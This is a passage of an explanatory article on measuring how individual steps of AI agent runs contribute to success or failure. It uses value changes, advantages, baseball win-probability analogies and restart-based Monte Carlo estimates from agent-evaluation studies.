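# Measuring how much individual AI actions contribute to the outcome of multi-step tasks

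## What it means for one action to decide a task

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, which it uses over many turns to carry out a task. After each action, the agent sees the result and uses it to choose the next action. Most evaluations score only the final outcome, such as whether the repaired software passes its tests. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the problem of dividing that score among the earlier actions is called *credit assignment*. The problem is older than language models, but agents make it harder. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, estimates that a typical agent task takes from ten to more than a hundred turns, with a single score at the end. People who repair agents, compare them or investigate their failures use other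 names for the same problem, including failure attribution and root-cause localization.

### A run and its parts

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trying to fix a real bug in Matplotlib, a Python charting library. The bug affected the spacing of subfigures, the panels into which a chart can be split. The agent confirmed the bug and, at step 5, read the code of the class that represents a subfigure. At step 6 it searched for a different class, GridSpec, because it assumed the spacing was handled there. The assumption was wrong, though the search itself did no damage. At step 17 the agent wrote out its mistaken diagnosis in full. It first edited the code at step 23 and got the first explicit sign of failure at step 31. It continued to step 57 and submitted a patch, which failed.

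A *run* (many papers say "trajectory") is the whole attempt, from the task description to the patch. A *step* is one action and the observation that follows it, such as the search command and the list of files it returned. The *history* after t steps is everything in the run so far, written h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t), where x is the task, each a is an action and each o is an observation. Before the first step, the history h_0 contains only the task.

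An agent's *policy* is the way it chooses its next action from a history. A language-model agent's policy depends on both the model and the software around it, often called a harness or scaffold, which passes tool replies to the model and carries out its calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Changing the prompt, the tools or the sampling settings also changes the policy, so a step that ruins a run for one agent may only delay another.

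The *outcome* is the final result of a task, usually scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Anthropic defines it as the final state of the environment, not the agent's closing message. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Graders can score the outcome incorrectly. In one test, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and served the customer better than the expected solution would have, but failed the test as written. Any analysis of which step caused that failure would rely on an incorrect score.

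The last item is the *budget*, the limit on how long the agent may run. Shen and colleagues allowed 100 steps. The budget affects attribution because a step can do harm just by using up time. An agent that finds the right fix at step 98 may have too few steps left to apply it.

### Why the same agent succeeds and fails

Asking which step decided a run makes little sense unless the run could have gone differently. In practice, the same agent often succeeds on one attempt at a task and fails on the next. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), usually drawing each from a probability distribution, so two runs soon diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on software tasks and found that results still varied when the "temperature" was set to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely token.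 They varied because the programs that serve the models round numbers differently depending on how they batch and parallelize the work. Tools and their timing can add further variation.

In one pair of their runs, a small difference in early reasoning was enough to change the outcome. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a Python framework for websites. Both runs, at temperature zero, began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They diverged at the 94th, where the agent planned to search for the class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, which led it to put the patch in the wrong place and break the program's syntax. In the second, it searched a whole directory, which led it to the right place and a success.

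Such differences add up. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Results also vary outside programming. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

Some tasks leave little room for luck. Shen and colleagues ran their main agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. It solved 77 of them every time, 28 never, and the other 45 only some of the time. Looking for the step that lost one of the 28 is probably a waste of effort, because the agent had little or no chance of success from the start, though eight failures do not prove that the chance was zero. Those failures must have some other cause, perhaps a missing skill or a faulty test.

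### Three questions in one

Saying that a step decided a task can mean at least three things: that the step was an error, that it changed the agent's chance of success, or that a different action at that point would have changed the result. Any one of these can be true of a step without the others being true.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a benchmark of agent runs with a label on every step, provides a widely used rubric for identifying errors. An action counts as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence available at the time. For example, an agent that opens the file more likely to contain a bug has made no error, even if the bug is in another file.

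An error in this sense may leave the agent's chance of success unchanged. Shen and colleagues had a human engineer and several models read the record of an agent's run on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The engineer and two of the models identified step 35 as the first mistake. The researchers also estimated the agent's chance of success by restarting it from points along the run, and found that this chance stayed roughly level until step 42.

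An action can also lose the task without anyone objecting to it. In one failed attempt to fix a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, every model that read the record of the run found no mistake. Yet the agent's chance of success fell by about 65 percentage points, to almost zero, at step 19, three steps before it first changed any code. The action at that step may have contained an error that all the models missed. But a reasonable action could also have this effect, because an agent can read a relevant file and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

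Several definitions of a "decisive" error depend on the remaining question, whether a different action would have changed the result. *CORRECT* (2025), a paper on failures in systems of several agents, defines the decisive step in a failed run as the earliest one whose replacement with a correct step would have led to success. This is different from asking how a step affected the chance of success, as the Matplotlib run shows. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts restarted just before step 6 and in none of 32 restarted just after it, so the step clearly mattered. But 23 of the 32 attempts restarted before step 6 also failed, so if the agent had made a different choice there and continued, both in its usual way, it would still have failed more often than not.

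Suppose someone had interrupted at step 20 and named the right class. The agent hadn't edited anything yet, so the correction could quite possibly have saved the run. The task was lost only in the sense that this agent would have failed if left to itself. An answer to "would a different action have changed the result?" therefore has to specify the different action and who carries on afterwards. Zhang makes the general point that changing the comparison action, the policy that continues or how far ahead one counts consequences changes the quantity being measured, even if every paper calls it "credit".

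A run can also remain recoverable long after it starts to look bad. In one Django run, the agent made its first edit at step 52 and met an explicit failure at step 54. It succeeded in 2 of 8 fresh attempts from step 60 and in all 8 from step 70. The original run lost this recovery after step 85 and hit the 100-step limit without a solution. Attributing the outcome to the first failure would therefore place the blame about thirty steps too early.

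Working definitions often combine these questions. The rubric that requires an error to be wrong on the evidence also requires it to contribute directly to the bad outcome, so a reader has to judge the action and guess at its effects in a single answer. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which robots carry out laboratory experiments, attributes a failed run to the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed. This rule is reasonable for sorting failures into types, but it does not cover the scikit-learn run, in which the chance of success disappeared and no reader could point to an error.

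### Cause and symptom

Shen and colleagues call the visible part of a failure the *symptom*, such as an error message, a failing test, or a patch that won't apply. The *cause* is the earlier step that made the symptom inevitable, such as a misread file or a wrong diagnosis. Because runs involve so much chance, the evidence often shows only that this step made the symptom much more likely. In the Matplotlib run, the cause came at step 6 and the first symptom at step 31, and none of the 24 steps between them gave an explicit warning.

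When an ordinary program hits an impossible operation, it tends to throw an exception immediately, whereas, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, an agent can fail silently and carry on to a wrong or unsafe result. Some runs show no symptom before the final grade, while others show symptoms in several places. *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives the example of a system of several agents in which one agent changes the format of some data, causing a second agent's call to an outside service to fail, along with a third agent's check. The repair belongs in the first agent, although the errors appear in the other two.

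*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work at the command line, identifies a third moment between cause and symptom, when the run becomes unrecoverable. Among failed runs, the median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point where recovery became impossible, and about 16 for the first outward evidence of failure. These medians are calculated separately for each event, so they can make the time for recovery look longer than it is in a typical run. The median gap between the decisive error and the point where recovery became impossible was just one step, though some runs stayed recoverable for much longer.

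The "cause" of a failure can mean more than one thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the step whose correction would have avoided the failure from the earliest deviation that led to it, and warns that the two "answer different questions". For example, a failure may start with a small mistake at step 4 that a check at step 15 would have caught. There may also be no single step to blame, if the agent's chance of success falls gradually.

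### Who needs the answer

Developers want to know what to change, and the symptom of a failure is a poor guide to that when they repair an agent by hand. It is also a poor guide for a program that monitors runs and restarts the bad ones, because waiting for the symptom means restarting them too late. It usually helps developers most to know whether a different action would have worked better at a given step, since there is nothing to fix at a step that no available change would have improved.

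Training requires a measure of whether an action did better or worse than what the agent would normally have done at that point, which has little to do with blame. Common methods instead give every action in a run the same credit. In Zhang's example, the dozens of correct actions that follow one wrong tool call at turn 3 receive the same penalty as the wrong call.

When evaluators compare agents, a final score can hide how each agent reached it. In *SaaS-Bench*, the Qwen model's best attempt at the expense task equalled that of Anthropic's Opus, but Qwen's other attempts showed that it couldn't reliably repeat that result. Knowing where Qwen's runs diverge would help evaluators tell whether it lacks a skill or has the skill but applies it unreliably.

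Investigators who must assign responsibility after an agent has done damage have more need than the others to keep the questions separate. They must establish both whether the action was wrong given what the agent knew and whether it affected the outcome, much as a court makes separate findings on fault and causation.

All of these people tend to start from failures, but successes need explaining too. If an agent solves a task in one attempt out of three, its chance of success must rise at some point during a run that solves it. A training method that rewards the whole run will also reward wasted steps and mistakes that happened to do no harm. In the successful Django run at temperature zero, for example, Bjarnason and colleagues credit the wide search with leading to a more careful analysis of the code. They may well be right, but the two runs differed in everything after the 94th token,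 and one pair of runs can't show whether the wide search caused the success or only came before it.

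## Counting each step as a change in the chance of success

Measuring how much the wide search changed the agent's chance of success would require many runs, some continuing from just before the search and some from just after it. Baseball analysts have long judged plays by a similar comparison. Jalovaara (2024), in *Win probability estimation for strategic decision-making in esports*, traces the practice to the early 1960s, when Lindsey used the scores of roughly two thousand professional games to estimate a team's chance of winning from partway through a game.

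### How baseball credits a play

In baseball, two teams take turns batting, usually over nine innings, and a team's turn ends when three of its players are out. A batter who reaches a base becomes a runner, and scores by getting round all four bases. Analysts can therefore describe the state of a game by the inning, the team at bat, the score, the number of outs and the bases with runners on them. To find a team's *win expectancy*, they look at past games that reached a comparable state and count how many teams in that position went on to win. Major League Baseball's glossary defines it this way in *Win Expectancy (WE)*.

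Counting works because the same states recur. Baseball-Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats* describes a grid of almost 10,000 states, made up of 24 combinations of outs and runners for each half of each inning and every score from eleven runs behind to eleven ahead. The site has about nine million plays to apply them to. Some states are still rare, so analysts also calculate win expectancy from data on smaller parts of the game. In *Win Expectancy*, Tangotiger started with the average number of runs that teams scored from each combination of outs and runners in 2010–2015, and used those averages to calculate win expectancy for every state of the game.

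*Win probability added* is the win expectancy after a play minus the win expectancy before it. The glossary entry *Win Probability Added (WPA)* gives an example from May 2015. Josh Donaldson of the Toronto Blue Jays came to bat in the ninth inning with his team two runs behind, two runners on base and nobody out. The Blue Jays had a 43% chance of winning. He hit a home run that won the game, so the play added 0.57. Baseball-Reference credits the whole change to the batter and subtracts it from the pitcher, while acknowledging that fielders and runners deserve some of it.

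The changes from each play in a stretch of a game sum to the overall change in win expectancy. In The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations*, Tom Tango, the analyst who supplied Baseball-Reference's tables, tallied the changes in one inning of a playoff game in October 2003. The Chicago Cubs entered the eighth inning three runs ahead of the Florida Marlins, with a win expectancy of 0.936. By the end of the Marlins' turn at bat, the Cubs were five runs behind and their win expectancy was 0.018. The play-by-play changes sum to −0.918, exactly the difference between the two values. The largest drop, 0.363, came when a hit by Derrek Lee tied the game.

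Tango also devised the *leverage index*, which measures how much is at stake in a situation before anyone knows what will happen. In his simplified example, the home team leads by three runs in the visitors' last turn at bat, and the visitors have two runners on base with nobody out. The home team's win expectancy is 0.841. Suppose only two things can happen next. With probability 0.67 the batter is out, and the figure rises by 0.069. With probability 0.33 he reaches first base with a single, and it falls by 0.140. The average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is

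0.67 × 0.069 + 0.33 × 0.140 = 0.092.

The average over all situations in real games is 0.0346, so this situation has a leverage index of 0.092 / 0.0346, or 2.7. FanGraphs' *Get to Know* reports that 10% of real situations have an index above 2 and 60% have one below 1. The index was 5.18 when Lee came to bat and 0.08 for the last batter of that inning, when the game was all but lost.

If we keep the signs, the two terms in Tango's example cancel, since 0.67 × 0.069 minus 0.33 × 0.140 is zero to three decimal places. The possible gains and losses have to balance because the win expectancy before a play is already an average over everything that may follow. The same is true for agents, which has some awkward consequences.

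### The same account for an agent

An agent's history takes the place of the state of the game. The *value* of a history is the probability that the agent succeeds if it carries on from there with its remaining budget:

V(h_t) = Pr(Y = 1 | h_t, π, B − t).

Here Y is the outcome, π is the agent's policy and B is the total number of steps it may take. Shen and colleagues use this definition. Before the first step, V(h_0) is simply the agent's success rate on the task. After the last step, T, nothing remains uncertain and V(h_T) equals Y. The *value change* of step t is

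d_t = V(h_t) − V(h_{t−1}).

An agent's history includes every word the agent has written, so the same history almost never recurs, and researchers can't look up its value in a table of past runs. Instead, they estimate the value by restarting the agent from that point many times, which takes a lot of compute, or by training a model to predict it, which introduces prediction errors. The reasoning below assumes the values are exact.

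The value changes in a run always sum to the outcome minus the starting value. To see why, write the sum out:

[V(h_1) − V(h_0)] + [V(h_2) − V(h_1)] + … + [V(h_T) − V(h_{T−1})].

When the changes are added up, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The sum is V(h_T) − V(h_0), which equals Y − V(h_0). If the agent fails a task that it usually solves, with a starting value of 0.9, the changes add up to −0.9. If the starting value is 0.1, they add up to −0.1 for a failure and +0.9 for a success.

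The intermediate values would cancel whatever they were, as long as the list began with the starting value and ended with the outcome. A correct total is therefore no evidence that any individual credit is accurate.

In a hypothetical example, an agent fixes a certain bug in 60% of its attempts. In one run, it first reads the right file, which raises its chance of success to 70%. It then adopts a wrong diagnosis, and the chance falls to 30%. At the third step, it chooses to run a test that might expose the mistake, which raises the chance to 35%. But the test server has a fault, so the agent loses time and gets no result, and the chance drops to 20%. At the fourth step, it writes and submits a patch, which fails.

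| Event | Value before | Value after | Change | Share of the 0.60 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: reads the right file | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 | −16.7% |
| Step 2: adopts a wrong diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | 66.7% |
| Step 3: chooses to run a test | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 | −8.3% |
| Step 3: the server fails | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 25.0% |
| Step 4: submits a patch that fails | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 33.3% |
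| Whole run | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 100% |

The last column follows Shen and colleagues, who divide each fall in value by the starting value to get a step's share of the responsibility. A negative share means the step raised the value. Because of these gains, a single share can exceed 100%. If the value had first risen to 0.95 and then fallen to 0.05 in one step, the share for that fall would be 150%.

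Taking the agent back to just before the diagnosis restores a value of 0.70, from which it would still fail three times in ten, so the 66.7% is not the chance that a correct diagnosis would have saved the run. Just before the last step, one in five of the patches the agent might have written would have passed. The one it wrote failed, so the change for that step is −0.20. A passing patch would have made the change +0.80, and the changes for the whole run would have summed to +0.40.

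### Separating the action from chance

Step 3 in the invented run has two entries because a step includes both an action and the environment's response to it. To separate them, one needs a value taken between the two, after the agent has chosen its action but before the response arrives. The usual symbol is Q(h, a), the agent's chance of success if it takes action a at history h and then carries on as usual. The *advantage* of the action is

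A_t = Q(h_{t−1}, a_t) − V(h_{t−1}),

and the part due to chance is

C_t = V(h_t) − Q(h_{t−1}, a_t).

The advantage and the chance part add up to the step's value change. For step 3, the advantage is 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 and the chance part is 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15. Someone who looked only at the values before and after the step would see a fall of 0.10 and might conclude that running the test was a mistake.

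Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive the split for reinforcement learning in general. They treat the environment as a second player, "nature", which chooses the response to each action at random, and they show that the chance part is nature's advantage. The outcome of a run is then the starting value plus the sum of the agent's and nature's advantages. They illustrate this with a lottery in which two people pick numbers and one wins. The winner's numbers had the same expected reward as any others, so picking them has an advantage of zero, and the whole gain comes from the draw.

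The figure of 0.35 must already include the risk of a fault. Suppose the server fails in one call out of ten, and a failure leaves the agent with a 0.20 chance of success. A working server must then leave it with about 0.367, since 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.367 = 0.35. The chance part is −0.15 when the server fails and about +0.017 when it works, so it averages to zero over many calls. If the responses at the other three steps would have been the same every time, the agent's actions account for 0.45 of the loss in this run and chance accounts for the remaining 0.15.

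In a deterministic environment, where the same action always brings the same response, a step's value change has no chance part and equals its advantage, as Shen and colleagues note. This holds even when the response surprises the agent. If the agent opens a file on a hunch and finds the bug there, the action gets all the credit because the file's contents were already fixed.

"Skill" is therefore a misleading name for the agent's part, because a lucky draw of tokens counts towards the advantage as much as a well-reasoned choice does. Even the rounding differences that made the two Django runs diverge at the 94th token count towards the agent's part, because they affected the run through what the agent wrote.

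The value can also stay the same because two contributions cancel. Earlier in the Cubs' bad inning, a spectator interfered with a ball that the Cubs' outfielder might have caught. The Cubs' win expectancy was 0.924 both before and after the play. But Tango estimated that it would have been 0.955 without the spectator, so he credited the pitcher and the outfielder with +0.031 and charged the spectator with −0.031. This assumes that the outfielder would have made the catch, which no one can verify from the record of the game.

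Researchers who test poker programs use this split because a player can make good decisions and still lose to bad cards. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) recounts that human professionals played for 20 days to test the poker program Libratus. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) looked for less noisy estimates by using chance events with known odds, such as the deal of a card. The parts of the result due to chance average zero in the long run, so subtracting them from a player's winnings removes noise without changing the expected result. *AIVAT* (2016) extends the correction to the decisions of players whose strategies the testers know. In its experiments, it reduced the standard deviation to about a third, so testers need about a tenth as many games.

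The poker correction stays unbiased even when the estimates of each position's value are crude, because the testers can calculate the probability of each card and so work out exactly what to subtract. Nobody knows the true probability of a server fault, so a researcher has to repeat the same action many times to find how much of the result of an agent's step is due to chance.

The credit each step gets also depends on where one takes the intermediate values. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, use value changes to train language models that call a search engine or run Python code. They take one value before the model writes its query, another when the raw output arrives, and a third after the model has condensed that output into a short note. A good query thus gets positive credit even if a careless note follows and gets negative credit, although the run has only one final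 score. But the credit for the query still includes the effect of whatever the tool happened to return. In the invented run, this method would assign the full −0.10 to the decision to run the test, including the part caused by the server fault. This hardly matters for searches of a fixed index, like theirs, but it would matter for live services.

Kumar and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 6.7 points higher on average across three sets of search questions than one trained with the best competing method. It also called tools 53% less often on questions it could answer from memory, and got more of them right. A needless search barely changes the chance of success, so it gets no credit. These results show that the credits are useful for training, but they don't directly test whether the credit for any particular step is accurate.

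### Why an essential action can earn nothing

The balance between gains and losses in Tango's example has an exact counterpart here. V(h) is the average of Q(h, a) over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how often it takes each one. Averaging the advantages with the same weights therefore gives

Σ π(a | h) A(h, a) = Σ π(a | h) Q(h, a) − V(h) = V(h) − V(h) = 0.

If the agent always takes the same action at some point, the average value of its actions there is just the value of that action, so the action's advantage is zero. Suppose an agent opens every task by reading the bug report, and could never succeed without it. This step still has an advantage of zero, because the starting value is based on the agent's usual behavior, which already includes reading the report.

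Bad habits don't show up in the scores of individual steps for the same reason. If an agent never checks its patches, skipping a check doesn't lower its chance of success, because that chance already reflects its habit of not checking. The habit only lowers the success rate on the task as a whole. A developer who looks for the largest drop in the chance of success during a run will find where the agent did worse than usual, but may miss a fault that all its runs share.

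The credit an action gets depends on how often the agent chooses it. Suppose one action leads to success 90% of the time and the only alternative leads to success 10% of the time. If the agent picks the better action in one run out of ten, its chance of success before acting is 0.18, so the better action gets a credit of +0.72 and the worse one gets −0.08. If it picks the better action in nine runs out of ten, its chance of success before acting is 0.82, and the credits are +0.08 and −0.72. The difference in credit between the two actions is 0.80 in both cases.

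Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that an action can deserve credit even when its advantage is zero. In their example, an agent that acts at random first chooses between two branches. On the first branch, its last action decides whether it wins, while on the second a coin toss decides, whatever the last action is. The chance of winning is one half on either branch, so the first choice has an advantage of zero, even in a run where the agent took the first branch and won through its last action. Li and colleagues argue that the first choice deserves credit in that run because it allowed the last action to affect the outcome. Whether it does depends on how one divides credit among actions that matter only in combination. They accept that the last action on the coin-toss branch should get zero credit, which matches its advantage.

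### Compared with whom?

The awkward results above come from measuring the agent against its own average. Two other baselines are common in games and sport.

Chess programs usually measure a move against the best one available. The program evaluates the position after the player's move and after the move it rates highest, and the difference is the player's loss. The lowest possible loss is zero, apart from errors in the program's evaluations. These evaluations assume strong play by both sides afterwards, so a move can count as a blunder even if the actual opponent would never have seen how to punish it.

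Another statistic, *wins above replacement*, compares a baseball player with a replacement-level player, someone of ordinary skill whom a team could sign at little cost. By one common definition, the replacement is 17.5 runs worse than average over 600 turns at bat, and about ten runs are worth one win. An average player is therefore worth about 1.75 wins above replacement over those 600 turns, but has a win probability added of zero. For an AI agent, the replacement might be a cheaper model that could do the same job.

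The choice can greatly change the measured contribution of a single step. In the invented run, suppose the right diagnosis leads to a value of 0.90 and the wrong one to 0.30, as before. Since the value beforehand was 0.70, this agent must make the right diagnosis in two runs out of three. Suppose also that a replacement-level agent makes it in one run out of six, which gives an average of 0.40. In every case, the original agent carries out the rest of the task.

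| Diagnosis | Against the agent's own average (0.70) | Against the best choice (0.90) | Against a replacement-level agent (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| Wrong | −0.40 | −0.60 | −0.10 |

The agent's own average is a suitable baseline for training. The best available action is a more useful baseline for developers, but it is hard to identify because an agent at a command line can type anything, and a researcher who finds a better action can't rule out a still better one. The replacement-level baseline has the advantage of giving some credit for routine competence. An agent that always reads the bug report gets credit for doing so if the replacement doesn't always read it.

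Li and colleagues list similar options for their method: a random policy, a fixed reference policy, or the agent's own policy, which they use in training. Zhang describes another option, the difference reward, which compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if a default action had replaced the real one. To calculate it, researchers have to rerun the environment or approximate it with a model.

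The credits still add up if the same policy supplies both the comparison and the continuation. Pan and Schölkopf show that their formula holds for a run by any agent, as long as all the values belong to one fixed policy. The last two columns of the table break this condition because the comparison comes from elsewhere while the original agent continues the run. Those figures are useful for diagnosis, but adding them to the figures for other steps can't be expected to recover the outcome.

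A fixed policy also makes it possible to compare agents, because a better agent gets a higher average total when all of them are measured against the same reference. An agent measured against itself averages zero over its runs, however good it is. If the reference solves a task 60% of the time and a new agent solves it 70% of the time, the new agent's advantages, calculated from the reference's values, sum to +0.10 in an average run. Similarly, win expectancy in baseball assumes average players throughout, so a strong hitter accumulates a positive total over a season.

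### Timing and circumstance

Many baseball followers distrust win probability added because it depends so heavily on when a play happens. In an example from The Hardball Times' *10 Lessons I Have Learned about Win Probability Added*, a single that scores a runner from second base with two out and the score tied adds 0.09 in the first inning and 0.39 in the ninth. Yet the run counts the same on the scoreboard in either inning, and the batter may have shown the same skill both times. A player's total also depends on opportunity. Baseball-Reference points out that the best relief pitchers, who tend to come in when games are tense, may build up totals as high as those of starting pitchers.

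Value changes for agents have the same property. If a task needs two independent fixes and the agent gets each one right half the time, the starting value is 0.25. Getting the first fix right raises the value to 0.50, a gain of 0.25, and getting the second right raises it to 1, a gain of 0.50. Both fixes were necessary and equally difficult, yet the later one gets twice the credit. If the agent had done them in the opposite order, the credits would have been swapped.

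The Hardball Times article accepts this and replies that win probability added "measures the story and not the value". After the first fix, the agent still had an even chance of failing at the second, and after the second fix, success was certain. The credits correctly describe how the chance of success changed in that run, so they help show where it was won or lost. That doesn't justify using the totals to rate agents or kinds of action, and the article agrees that win probability added is not the best statistic for rating players.

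Total win probability added may be a poor predictor of later performance. For example, the Baltimore Orioles' relief pitchers had the highest combined total on record in 2012, at 13.9 wins, but only 0.42 in 2013, which ranked 21st in the major leagues. In 2013 they did badly in most of their ten most critical appearances, which weigh heavily in the total.

One correction is to divide each play's win probability added by its leverage index, so that a play counts the same in a tense moment as in a quiet one. In 2013 Mike Trout led the major leagues on this adjusted measure and came ninth on the unadjusted one. The adjustment also changed which of his hits counted most, from a single in the eighth inning of a tied game to a home run in a first inning.

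An agent's leverage at a given point could be measured as the average size of its possible advantages. For the diagnosis in the invented run, that is 2/3 × 0.20 + 1/3 × 0.40, or about 0.27. The correction fails where the agent always does the same thing, because it divides by leverage, which is zero there. Baseball-Reference has a milder form of this problem. In 2008 the leverage of 1.4% of plays rounded to zero, and for these the site substitutes a figure based on the average for that type of play.

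Averaging over many runs is another way to reduce the effect of circumstance. Jalovaara does this for League of Legends, a video game in which teams buy equipment as they play. Players buy some items mainly when they are already winning, so a high win rate among teams that own an item may be weak evidence that the item helps. He proposes measuring the average change in win probability that goes with a purchase, which accounts for how well the team was doing beforehand. The same problem can arise with agents. If an agent tends to run the full set of tests only when its patch is nearly right, runs with that step will succeed more often than runs without it, even if the tests never change what the agent does next. The average change in the chance of success at that step would then be close to zero.

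## Measuring the chance of success by restarting the agent

The value of a history is a probability, so the most direct way to measure it is to repeat the trial and count successes. To estimate an agent's chance of success after step 20 of a run, researchers restart the agent from that point many times and let it finish the task each time. If it succeeds in S of K continuations, the estimated value is S/K. Subtracting the estimate just before a step from the estimate just after it gives an estimate of the step's value change.

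Statisticians call these Monte Carlo estimates. An early use with language models was in mathematics, where there is no environment to rebuild.

### Step values in mathematics

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to score each step of a written solution without paying people to label the steps. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it, had a language model (the "completer") finish the solution eight times, and compared the eight answers with the known correct one. The label was either the share of answers that were correct or, more crudely, 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. They trained on the cruder labels because these fitted more easily into standard training software.

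The crude score can rate a step highly even when success from that point is unlikely. If the completer has only a 10% chance of success, at least one of eight completions will be correct 57% of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57. The scores were still useful for training. Wang and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 77.9% of GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The model solved 84.1% when they rewarded it for each step, and 81.8% when they rewarded it only for whole solutions.

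These scores measure the completer's chance of success. If a different model wrote the solution, they may be a poor measure of that model's chance.

Completing a solution from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the compute with a binary search for the first wrong step, starting in the middle of the solution. If no completion from there is correct, the error is very likely in the first half. Otherwise, the search moves to the second half. A 64-step solution then needs completions from about six points instead of 64.

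This shortcut assumes that an agent never recovers a solution once it has lost it, but agents often do. The Django run described earlier had a poor chance of success at step 60 but a very good one at step 70. With a little bad luck, every restart from step 60 would have failed, and a binary search would have continued in the wrong half of the run.

*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of sampling for agents in ScienceWorld and AlfWorld, two simulated environments in which the agent reads descriptions and types actions. The paper uses the step scores to test whether a model's internal activations can be used to tell if the model is on course.

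### Rebuilding the situation

A half-finished mathematical solution is only text, so pasting it back into the model restores everything. A coding agent has also changed files, and if those files don't match its messages when it restarts, the measured chance of success is for a situation that never occurred.

Shen and colleagues rebuild each situation by rerunning the agent's recorded commands. They start a fresh container, an isolated copy of the task's software and files, and execute the commands in order without calling the model. After each command, they compare its output and a fingerprint of the container's state with the recorded versions. The fingerprint includes the list of changed files and the command's return code.

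Some differences are harmless, such as the time of day or the address of an object in memory. Before the first agent run, Shen and colleagues wrote 26 rules to mask these. They also accept output that contains the same lines in a different order. Any other mismatch disqualifies the run.

They save a copy of the container at the start, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the last step. To reach a step between two saved copies, they load the earlier copy and replay the commands from there, with the same checks.

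The agent then receives only its recorded messages up to that step and continues with a new random seed and the steps it has left. Nothing in the messages reveals the restart, so the agent is in the same position as in the original run. The benchmark's tests grade the patch it submits.

If the procedure works, restarting the agent at step 0 should reproduce its usual success rate. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference on the five runs they checked, but this was a weak test, with only eight continuations for each run. They also measured 30 points twice, with eight continuations each time. The two estimates agreed exactly at 21 points, and the largest gap was 0.38. Ten of the 30 points were one step before the end of a failed run, where both estimates were zero. Agreement was weaker at the other 20 points, where the estimates matched exactly at 11.

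### How many continuations are enough

If the true value is V, the standard error of an estimate from K continuations is

√(V(1 − V)/K).

With V near 0.5 and K = 32, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.09. A value change is the difference between two such estimates, each with its own error, so its standard error is √2 times larger, or about 0.125. A drop of 0.25 is only two standard errors, roughly the smallest drop that one can distinguish from no drop.

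| Continuations per point | Standard error of one value near 0.5 | Standard error of a value change | Upper bound on the value if none succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.09 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The last column uses the one-sided 95% Wilson bound, a standard formula for proportions. Even eight failures out of eight are compatible with a value of up to 0.25.

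Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. Measuring every step of a 75-step run with a standard error of 0.05 on each change would take 200 continuations from each of 75 points, or 15,000 in total. Shen and colleagues used 15,576 for all 47 runs in their main study. They kept the number this low only by measuring most points roughly and concentrating on the places where the value seemed to fall.

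### Choosing the runs

The main agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, run in a small open-source harness called mini-swe-agent. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent solved the task in 68% of its 1,200 runs.

Shen and colleagues built curves only for tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts. This excludes tasks that the agent almost never solves, where no step can lower the chance of success much, and tasks that it almost always solves, which yield few failed runs to study.

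Only 21 of the 150 tasks met this condition, and they produced 84 failed runs. About 280 of the agent's roughly 380 failures came from tasks that it solved once or never. The curves therefore describe only a minority of the agent's failures, all on tasks that it solved more than once.

Shen and colleagues sampled a mix of shorter and longer runs from the 84, with at most three from any task. After replacing some they couldn't rebuild, they had 47. The agent had used all 100 steps in 18 of these.

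### Spending continuations where the value falls

The schedule for each run begins with a rough screening of eight continuations from each saved copy of the container. If the estimates at two neighboring copies differ by at least 0.25, the schedule adds measurements between them to find where the value fell. For a drop between steps 5 and 10, it measures step 7, and then step 6 if most of the drop came before step 7. It continues until it has narrowed the drop to two consecutive steps, and it covers up to three drops per run.

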